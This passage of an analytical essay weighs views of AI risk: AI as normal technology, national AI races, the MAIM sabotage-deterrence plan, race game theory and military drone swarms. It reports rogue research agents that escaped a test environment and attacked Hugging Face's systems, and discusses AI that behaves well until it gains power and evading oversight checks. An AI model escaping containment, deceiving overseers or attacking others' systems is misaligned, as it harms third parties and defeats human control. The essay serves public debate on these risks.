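They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. Factory work changed in a similar way, as people who once did most of the lifting and shaping by hand now largely monitor and program machines. A truck driver's job is also less exposed to automation than it looks, because drivers inspect and repair the vehicle, secure and guard the load, and deal with customers. Most of these tasks will be automated long after highway driving.

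The methods on the list are attractive largely because they don't require anyone to solve alignment, but they work only if companies install them and keep them switched on.

### A different remedy for each danger

Narayanan and Kapoor place the main responsibility for accidents on developers and the companies that deploy AI. They argue that customers abandon products that fail, and that safety regulation should cover the cases where customers don't.

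Arms races occur when rivals neglect safety to win. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers did this because the harm fell on other people, and the races ended when regulators made companies pay for it. In the self-driving industry, the cautious Waymo leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference, but the sample is small, and they offer social media as a counterexample. Social media companies competed hard with recommendation algorithms that critics blame for many social ills, yet neither customers nor regulators did much to stop them. Everyone can see which product failed after a car crash, while researchers still argue about what social media has done, so each industry needs a different remedy. Narayanan and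 Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument can't be used to dismiss fears about armed robot swarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the AI model to prevent misuse, because the model has little information about its user. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. A model that refuses all such requests is useless to honest people, but one that doesn't lets a criminal assemble an attack from harmless-looking pieces. They would therefore place defences where the attack lands, in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would place them where someone tries to obtain the materials.

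Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to limit the damage from misalignment, and they also argue that the way organisations adopt technology offers protection. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ran red lights and stole them, its owners would shut it down that day. A system has to behave sensibly in many minor jobs before anyone gives it an important one, so an AI that takes orders far too literally would never get control of a factory. This argument doesn't rule out a system that behaves well only until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine the system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Those who fear superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable system would defeat any such check.

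Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that more research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different, because nobody can measure in advance what leaders will decide. But whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on what companies, governments and criminals decide to do with it, so the risk resembles nuclear war at least as much as an asteroid.

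People who see AI as a controllable tool worry more about inequality, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power than about existential threats. They expect these harms to come from companies and governments using AI as intended. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends helping society withstand shocks and recover (resilience) over keeping powerful AI in few hands (nonproliferation).

### Intelligence without the wish to dominate

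Yann LeCun is more dismissive of the threat than Narayanan and Kapoor are. When someone claimed that AI would kill everybody within three years, he answered that there was no chance, according to Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. Like Pinker, they attributed that wish in humans to evolution, particularly to life in groups where rank matters. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and apparently have no wish to dominate.

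One objection is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with no ambition may still need power to finish its job. In a 2019 online debate with Stuart Russell, LeCun replied that a coffee-fetching robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

LeCun gives a good reason to think that dominance isn't an automatic result of intelligence. His argument suits machines whose goals engineers write down, and he has proposed a design of this kind, in which the system may choose only actions that satisfy explicit objectives and guardrails. Today's agents get their goals from training instead, so his safeguards mostly apply to machines that nobody sells yet.

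### Delangue and the closed companies

Rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, still rated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as "close to zero" at a WIRED event in Miami on 4 November, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports. In Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*, an interview from before the attack, he blames science fiction for the fear. He thinks people attribute human motives to software and then panic about those motives. He considers existential risk worth studying but wants more attention given to bias, misinformation and disruption to work.

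Delangue worries most that a few companies develop the most capable models behind closed doors, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face CEO 称 AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车*. He wants more developers to build, inspect and improve models in public, so that no small group monopolises the talent, computing power and technology. The attack on his company fits this worry fairly well, since the model mainly responsible was an OpenAI research model that outsiders could not examine.

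Criminals can download open models too, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Delangue answers that openness lets many more people look for faults and build defences. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they find.

His estimate is a personal judgement, as Exame points out, and no investigation of the attack measured such a rate. He also has money at stake. Hugging Face earns its money from open models, and in September the chip-maker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is even more confident, and told CBS News that there was a "0 per cent chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance* notes that Huang has an obvious commercial interest in AI's continued growth. His forecast also covers only about four years, so someone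 could accept it and still fear that AI will end the world in the 2040s.

### Who gets the blame

Another argument for calling AI a tool is the moral one that it keeps attention on the people responsible. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and newspapers write that the AI "decided" to attack, readers may forget to ask who gave it an internet connection. Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

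Huang similarly thinks talk of doomsday could excuse AI companies from liability and cybersecurity laws that already bind them. He also opposes new AI regulation, which makes the argument convenient for Nvidia. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm for Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

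Someone can accept all this and still fear extinction, because holding people responsible for a disaster doesn't prevent it. Engineers are responsible if their dam bursts, but it can still burst. People who warn of an AI takeover are often the most eager to hold the companies accountable, and describing an AI agent as hard to control doesn't make it a legal person.

Calling AI a tool can also shift blame. Makers of dangerous products have long blamed the people who misuse them, and an AI company could blame its customers in the same way. Defenders of the tool view can answer that product liability law already lets people sue the maker of a defective tool, without anyone having to decide whether the tool has a mind. The moral argument is therefore a strong one about how courts and journalists should treat AI companies, but it has no bearing on how capable their systems will become.

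### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would soon turn AI tools into agents that act without human approval. If two firms trade shares with the same software, but only one has an employee approve each trade, the other will be faster and cheaper and will take its business. Gwern also argued that agents become more intelligent than passive tools, because they can learn more from the same resources by choosing which experiments to run, which data to examine and how long to think.

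Narayanan and Kapoor agree that letting AI handle large tasks from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation". They expect the risks to limit how often people do this, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth running. Gwern's point about intelligence troubles them less, because they already concede that capabilities will grow.

Gwern was right that AI would move toward agents, as the market for them shows. But an agent that its users can still correct and stop remains a tool, so the spread of agents does not refute the normal technology view.

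The disagreement is about whether errors hurt the people who chose to give the AI autonomy. A trading firm whose software loses money will quickly restrict it. If the software harms strangers, the firm may never notice or may not care. Narayanan and Kapoor's own history of industrial safety includes many such companies, which regulators had to correct because the market did not.

### Slow growth and fast attacks

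In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) calls the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest pieces about AI and finds that the economic evidence fits it. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists were still gaining jobs and pay. Narayanan had used radiology as a case study in a talk based on the essay, because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists.

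Thompson then asks what would follow if the essay were wrong. No earlier technology has built a better version of itself, and he notes that cars did not "transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will reach recursive self-improvement by 2028. The first country to get there might gain a lasting advantage over the rest. AI can therefore pose abnormal risks even while the economy looks normal.

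An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) put it to Narayanan that anything on the scale of electricity is rather abnormal. If so, part of the dispute is over the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to concerns about self-improvement by arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model would not remove the need to wait for a drug trial, a building permit or a customer's trust.

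The stages of adoption slow down a hospital that wants to use AI safely, but they don't slow down someone attacking it. An attacker needs no approval from the hospital's managers and can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten. Hacking also turns capability directly into power, because a successful hacker gains access that nobody granted. This weakens the separation between capability and power in an important case. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept much of this. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) singles out cyberattacks as something agents can carry out autonomously and calls for urgent action.

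### How the predictions have fared

The prediction of slow economic change has held up so far. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet fully do any job that existed in 2022, not even translation or customer support. This is early evidence, because a forecast about decades is unlikely to be proved wrong by its second year.

The incidents of 2026 also support the expectation that trouble would appear gradually and visibly. The agents misbehaved while they were still bad at hiding it, and the public reacted strongly. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares most of the alarming incidents to crash-testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking, and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. OpenAI had indeed reduced its safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. But unlike cars in a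 crash test, these agents escaped the test environment and damaged other people's systems.

That incident casts doubt on a more basic claim, that risk comes mainly from deployment. In the story of the paperclip robot, organisations filter out bad systems before trusting them with anything important. OpenAI had not released the research model to anyone, so no customer could have rejected it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected companies to take basic precautions, and have since said they were too confident about this. Their belief that AI would favour defenders in cybersecurity is also in doubt.

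Two of their predictions were unusually specific. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction still held in mid-2026, but narrowly. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that AI models beat the median member of the public, though in mid-2026 they trailed superforecasters by about 20%. The institute's trend line had them catching up around the middle of 2027.

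In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had the model debate people online. When given a few personal details about its opponents, it was the more persuasive side in about 64% of the debates where one side did better than the other. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests. They also don't count persuading people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. Their prediction hasn't been refuted, partly because researchers would have to persuade people to harm themselves to test it fairly.

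Results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They expected AI to leave people far behind in few intellectual tasks besides chess. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), and AI has settled many more open problems since. Speed alone doesn't explain the disproof, because mathematicians had had 80 years to find it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics, like chess, allows a program to practise easily and check its answers, and that a proof gives nobody power over a city. That would defend their view of power, but they would have to give up some of what they said about human ability.

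The prediction with the most at stake concerns preparation for catastrophic risks. In the talk where he discussed radiologists, Narayanan said there was work to do "but we're on track". *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an October 2026 essay in his and Kapoor's newsletter, is much more pessimistic. It treats warnings of extinction as sincere but mistaken, then describes how badly governments prepare for disasters that nobody disputes. A 2019 report estimated that adequate protection against pandemics would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. Even after COVID, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed.

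## The case that AI is a decisive instrument of national power

Someone can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a tool and still want governments to treat it as an emergency, because a rival country might get the best version first. The US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, called AI a race that the country cannot lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. People who hold this view also call AI an existential threat, but they often mean a loss of national power that humanity would survive. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains that security specialists use the term this way.

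### From a tool to a race

The argument is that AI could add to a country's military and economic strength. Jim Mitre of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that studies security policy, asked US senators what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1%, at the touch of a button (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). A country with such a workforce could search every foreign power grid for flaws while repairing its own. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Mitre also warned of the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon". Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

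A lead in AI may grow, because better AI systems can help design their successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Amodei's remark that, for this reason, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

If AI is decisive for national power, a country that slows down alone gives away its lead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the think tank's evidence was a superintelligence plan, backed by more than $53 billion, that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced.

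Most of the urgency comes from the claim that a lead in AI compounds. If it doesn't, AI resembles radar or satellites, which governments fund heavily without believing that a few months' delay would be fatal. The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one first would bring no advantage.

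### *Superintelligence Strategy* and the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang dropped that assumption in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They think superintelligence could give one country the kind of dominance the conquistadors had over the Aztecs, but that it could also escape human control or help terrorists. They recommend limiting who has access to advanced chips and dangerous capabilities, staying competitive with China, and deterring any country from racing for dominance.

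"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its deterrence idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If an American company built superintelligence, China would be in danger from the system itself if the company lost control of it, and from the United States if the company kept control. China therefore has a reason to stop the project, and the United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Each government, expecting sabotage, should hold back.

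The plan's main proposed red line is fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. If Chinese spies learned that an American company had thousands of AI systems doing this, China might first hack the company and corrupt its training runs, then secretly damage the data centre's power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. Each step would give the United States a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such attacks feasible because the largest data centres are hard to put underground and most AI companies have poor security.

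The plan depends on AI projects remaining somewhat vulnerable to attack. It discourages countries from fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals see an escalation, and it favours remote sites for data centres, where an attack would kill fewer people.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, which relies on the victim's ability to strike back after an attack. Under MAIM, a country instead attacks before its rival has finished building anything. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

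### Objections to the sabotage plan

A government can't respond to a project it hasn't noticed. Arnold points to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It surprised senior American officials, partly because better algorithms had let DeepSeek use less computing power than the officials expected. Counting chips and data centres would have missed this advance. Such counts could also cause a false alarm, for instance if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistook this for a race to superintelligence. A government that thinks missing a real race would be fatal has a reason to attack on weak evidence.

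Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years to notice automated research, and that inspections could make detection more reliable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that relying on inspections is circular, because a country needs them to know when to threaten sabotage, but the plan uses that threat to secure them.

The red line is also unclear. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that a nuclear attack is a clear event to respond to, whereas companies automate research gradually and no single week's progress looks worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can also deter. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have other reasons to leave the grid alone.

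Even a well-timed attack might only slow a rival's AI project, because developers can go back to a saved copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other and both kept building. To stop a determined rival, a country might have to threaten much more than the rival's AI projects.

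That makes escalation the most serious objection. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack, then disperse and harden their data centres and build up resilience. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice on data centres.

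Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are mostly describing the dangers of any race to superintelligence. They have a point, because spies would misread rival projects with or without a doctrine. But a mistake does more harm if a government has already promised to act on what its spies report. MIRI's objection is narrower. It doesn't reject force in principle, but wants the threshold set much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor.

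In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts numbers on the idea, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads. Delaney's estimates, which are all personal judgements, are a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The product is about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But the first two steps already produce that delay, so on these figures its probability is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

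### The race as a two-player game

Abraham and colleagues model the race as a choice two countries make at the same time. Each can develop artificial general intelligence carefully or race to it by spending less on safety. Exactly one country gets there first. If either races, both face the expected harm from a catastrophe, such as losing control of the system.

Suppose that coming first is worth 10 points to a country and coming second is worth 2. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances, so each expects 6 points before any catastrophe. A country that races against a careful rival raises its chance of winning to 70%. The table gives each country's expected score for a small and a large shared cost. (The structure is Abraham and colleagues', and the numbers are only an illustration.)

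| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | Racer 6.6, rival 3.4 | Racer 4.6, rival 1.4 |
| Both race | 5 each | 3 each |

When the cost is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. It earns 6.6 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3.4 against a racing one. Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, though each would get 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

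When the cost is 3, racing against a careful rival earns only 4.6, so a country that trusts its rival to be careful should be careful too. But if the rival races, racing earns 3 and holding back earns only 1.4, so it is still better to race. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both countries are careful and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

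When a rival is careful, a country does better to be careful too, rather than race, if the shared cost exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second and *x* is the careful country's chance of beating a racing one. In the example, this threshold is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. Restraint therefore becomes more attractive if governments narrow the gap between winning and losing, for example by sharing the benefits, or if they worry more about catastrophe.

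However, neither government will hold back unless both are worried about losing control of AI. If one puts the harm at 3 and knows that the other puts it at 1, it should expect the other to race, and its best response is to race too. A government can therefore sincerely fear losing control of AI and still speed up.

This result depends on the questionable assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, illustrates it with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but a single candle could burn it down. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well light some too, even though both would be better off if neither did.

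Conitzer also analyses a version of the game in which the risks add up. Starting recursive self-improvement is worth 1 point to the country that starts it, but does *r* points of expected damage to both countries. If *r* is ¾, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each country gains ¼ by going ahead, but if both do, each ends up at −½. If *r* is 1½, going ahead leaves a country half a point worse off whatever its rival does, so "they will do it anyway" is no reason to join in. Conitzer thinks the real situation is somewhere between the two models. The risks from two projects would add up if the projects had separate flaws, but less so if they shared the same flaw, as Amodei fears.

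Roussel and colleagues compare racing with a complete pause and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that a pause can serve each country's own interests if each considers losing control of AI bad enough, and that a race is hardest to avoid when the two countries are nearly level. With a clear gap, the leader may pause while the country behind takes the opportunity to race. They concede that the room for a pause "currently appears limited". Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral about the answer, but readers can check the algebra.

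In practice governments choose repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Abraham and colleagues show that this helps less when artificial general intelligence is likely to arrive soon, because there may be no later rounds in which to punish anyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated race in which two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe ones earn 1. Both players earn more over the whole race if both play safe once the maximum accumulated risk passes about 13%, but the unsafe move was still tempting in every round, and falling behind pushed players towards it.

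None of this shows how large the shared cost is. Anyone who uses the game to argue for racing has to take a position on existential risk first, and also believe that careful development is safe. In Abraham and colleagues' model, careful development carries no catastrophic cost, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares would reject.

### How long a lead would last

Racing may increase the danger to every country because it leaves less time to test AI systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) extends this objection to MAIM. Countries trying to stay competitive while policing their rivals would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side, which could encourage the power-seeking that Carlsmith fears. MAIM's deterrence would probably also be temporary, because chips and algorithms would keep improving.

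Leading in AI may also bring less of an advantage than proponents of this view suppose. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted longer, roughly four years according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

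Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Mazarr expects long delays before a discovery becomes an advantage. Even some people at Anthropic seem to agree, judging by a company post that Conitzer quotes. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable a whole arsenal, and dozens of surviving warheads would make an attempt at conquest extremely dangerous.

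The case for racing is weaker if the lead is less decisive. If coming second were worth 7 points instead of 2, racing against a careful rival would bring an extra 0.6 points, less than even the small shared loss in the table. The case for racing is therefore strongest if AI progress is about to become explosive, which is also when people would have the least time to notice a misaligned system.

### Who escapes scrutiny

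Critics also object to treating AI as a security matter. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once a government defines technological primacy as a security need, it can call any slowdown strategically dangerous. This helps companies because a rule that delays a product can then seem to help China. MIRI suggests that governments may let private firms proceed because they fear losing the race if they interfere.

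Security agencies can avoid questions in the same way. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon is good at assessing risks but has shirked that responsibility with AI, Népszava reports. Arnold expects rivals who fear sabotage to become extremely secretive, and hiding a project from foreign spies usually hides it from journalists and independent evaluators too. Amodei's plan for pacing starts with outside evaluators, so secrecy could block the checks that people worried about misalignment want most.

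Some secrecy is justified because publishing an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers. Security agencies can have legal powers to inspect a company that would otherwise refuse. Evaluators with security clearances could examine a secret project without publishing its methods. The critics' complaint applies most clearly when officials cite China as a reason to avoid inspections altogether.

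## Whether robot swarms could threaten humanity

Governments in this race also want drones that coordinate their own attacks. Unlike an AI system confined to computers, an armed swarm can kill people directly. It could kill enormous numbers of people, but whether it could kill everyone depends more on how many drones somebody can build than on how sophisticated the software is.

### How a swarm coordinates

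In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a 2020 study published by the US Air Force, Zachary Kallenborn counts drones as a swarm only if they adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. He uses "drones en masse" for groups that don't, such as a hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots or following preprogrammed routes. These are easier to build than a swarm, but people struggle to direct very large numbers of them.

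Many swarms rely partly on local rules. Each drone keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and steers towards the goal. It doesn't need data on the whole group's position, and when one drone crashes, the others close the gap.

Drones following local rules can't see what is behind the next hill, so they also share a map. Each one broadcasts the position of whatever its sensors detect, and the others add it to their copies. When a scout finds an air-defence radar, attack drones several miles back can plan a route around it.

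The swarm then has to divide up the work, which engineers call task allocation. In one common method, drones bid for tasks according to their distance, battery charge and weapons. Suppose drone A is 2 km from a radar and 3 km from a missile launcher, while drone B is 3 km from the radar and 9 km from the launcher. If A takes the nearer target, the drones fly 11 km in total. If A takes the launcher and leaves the radar to B, they fly 6 km. A good algorithm finds the better division without human help and runs again if A crashes. Kallenborn points out that others can easily copy such an algorithm once someone has written it, though a swarm that works reliably in battle still takes serious design and testing.

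A swarm can also combine armed drones, drones with sensors, drones that relay messages, and dummies that draw enemy fire. It can do all this without any goal beyond the one its operators set, so even a very sophisticated swarm may still be a tool.

### What today's swarms decide

People still mostly decide what military swarms attack, and the swarms mostly decide how to move. In 2017 the US Defense Department demonstrated 103 small, unarmed drones that made decisions collectively. According to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*, Israel was the first to use a swarm in combat, in May 2021. In a December 2020 test, the American Golden Horde programme used two weapons that chose their behaviour from a playbook written beforehand by people. The weapons hit the wrong target, according to Beyond the Horizon.

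The war in Ukraine provides far more evidence about drones than about swarms. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Most of these drones have had human pilots, and in January 2026 Amodei described drone warfare there as not yet fully autonomous. Jamming creates pressure to make drones more autonomous, because a drone that loses its pilot's signal must finish the attack by itself or fail.

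American programmes are moving in the same direction. DroneXL (2026) reports that SpaceX is competing in a secret Pentagon contest to build swarms that obey spoken commands. US Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, a system that would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously, according to Argumenty i Fakty's summary of an American audit (*Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*).

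In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. It expects a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor, and the doctrine states that fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the statement does not contradict what the doctrine expects in the future.

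The Pentagon also wants far more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Part of its mission is "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. Hegseth argues in the founding memo that cheap, precise weapons built in huge numbers now threaten expensive ships and aircraft, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The Army plans to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and scouting systems by fiscal 2028.

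The command is still a plan. The president can create it without a new law, but its special budget and purchasing powers may need one, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is doubtful.

### The Pentagon's review rules

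The current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons (those with humans on or out of the loop) before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. An approved weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings.

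A design rule that matters especially for swarms requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Operators also need clear procedures for switching off the weapon's functions.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. For example, a ship's crew may use a supervised autonomous system to shoot down incoming missiles or drones, because the targets are machines and people have little time to react. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, so it would not cover a swarm of AI agents that attacked a power grid.

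In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive says the reviews use a simple checklist of existing rules, and complains that many people inside the department wrongly believed autonomous weapons were forbidden. Critics think the rules are too loose. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is, and that officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Such a need is most likely to arise during a war, when the military would also be most tempted to use an untested swarm. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

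The directive is mainly a safeguard against weapons that malfunction or exceed their orders. It doesn't limit how many copies of an approved weapon the military may buy, and the people most afraid of swarms worry mostly about their numbers.

### Why some people fear swarms

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt people and kill them with small explosive charges. Stuart Russell, who created it, wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want". To shoot 100,000 people, an army needs thousands of willing soldiers, along with officers, food and transport. With autonomous drones, killing ten times as many people takes more drones but hardly any more soldiers.

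Kallenborn considers whether swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He argues that they can meet any threshold for harm, since 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would cause mass casualties by almost any definition. This argument is too broad, because 10,000 ordinary bombers would also meet the threshold.

Kallenborn's stronger argument is that the weapons could hit the wrong people. A fully autonomous drone has to tell whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake. Even if it's a rifle, the person may be a farmer, or a wounded soldier whom the laws of war protect. South Korea's automatic gun turrets on the northern border avoid most of this problem because few civilians go there and the turrets stay where soldiers put them, but an armed drone might follow a target into a town. Kallenborn concludes that swarms count as weapons of mass destruction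 only if they are both armed and fully autonomous. Treaties that ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit would then apply to them.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines may eventually be better than soldiers at sparing civilians. A robot can risk being shot while it checks a target, and it doesn't panic or want revenge. If Arkin is right, Kallenborn's reason for the label is weaker. But a swarm that can reliably tell people apart would also be better at hunting down everyone on a list.

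According to START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, Kallenborn puts swarms on a level with chemical weapons, biological weapons that don't spread from person to person, and perhaps small nuclear weapons. He doesn't claim that swarms could cause extinction. In a Modern War Institute article, he uses Intel's drone displays to show how easily numbers can grow, from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. The displays show that one company could keep that many drones in the air at once, but the drones followed flight paths that a computer had planned beforehand, so they weren't a swarm by Kallenborn's own definition.

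Amodei imagines a far larger force of "millions or billions" of armed drones. Capable AI would control each drone locally, and a still more capable system would coordinate them across the world. Amodei thinks this could be an "unbeatable army", able to defeat any military and to follow every citizen around. AI would also design the drones, protect them from jamming and speed up their manufacture, so only a country with comparable AI could match them. Amodei is describing AI much more capable than today's, and the forecast depends heavily on how fast factories could expand.

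### The arithmetic of killing everyone

If a country built five million armed drones a year, and each killed one person with nobody fighting back, killing eight billion people would take 1,600 years. The drones would never kill everyone, because about 130 million people are born each year and the world's population would keep growing.

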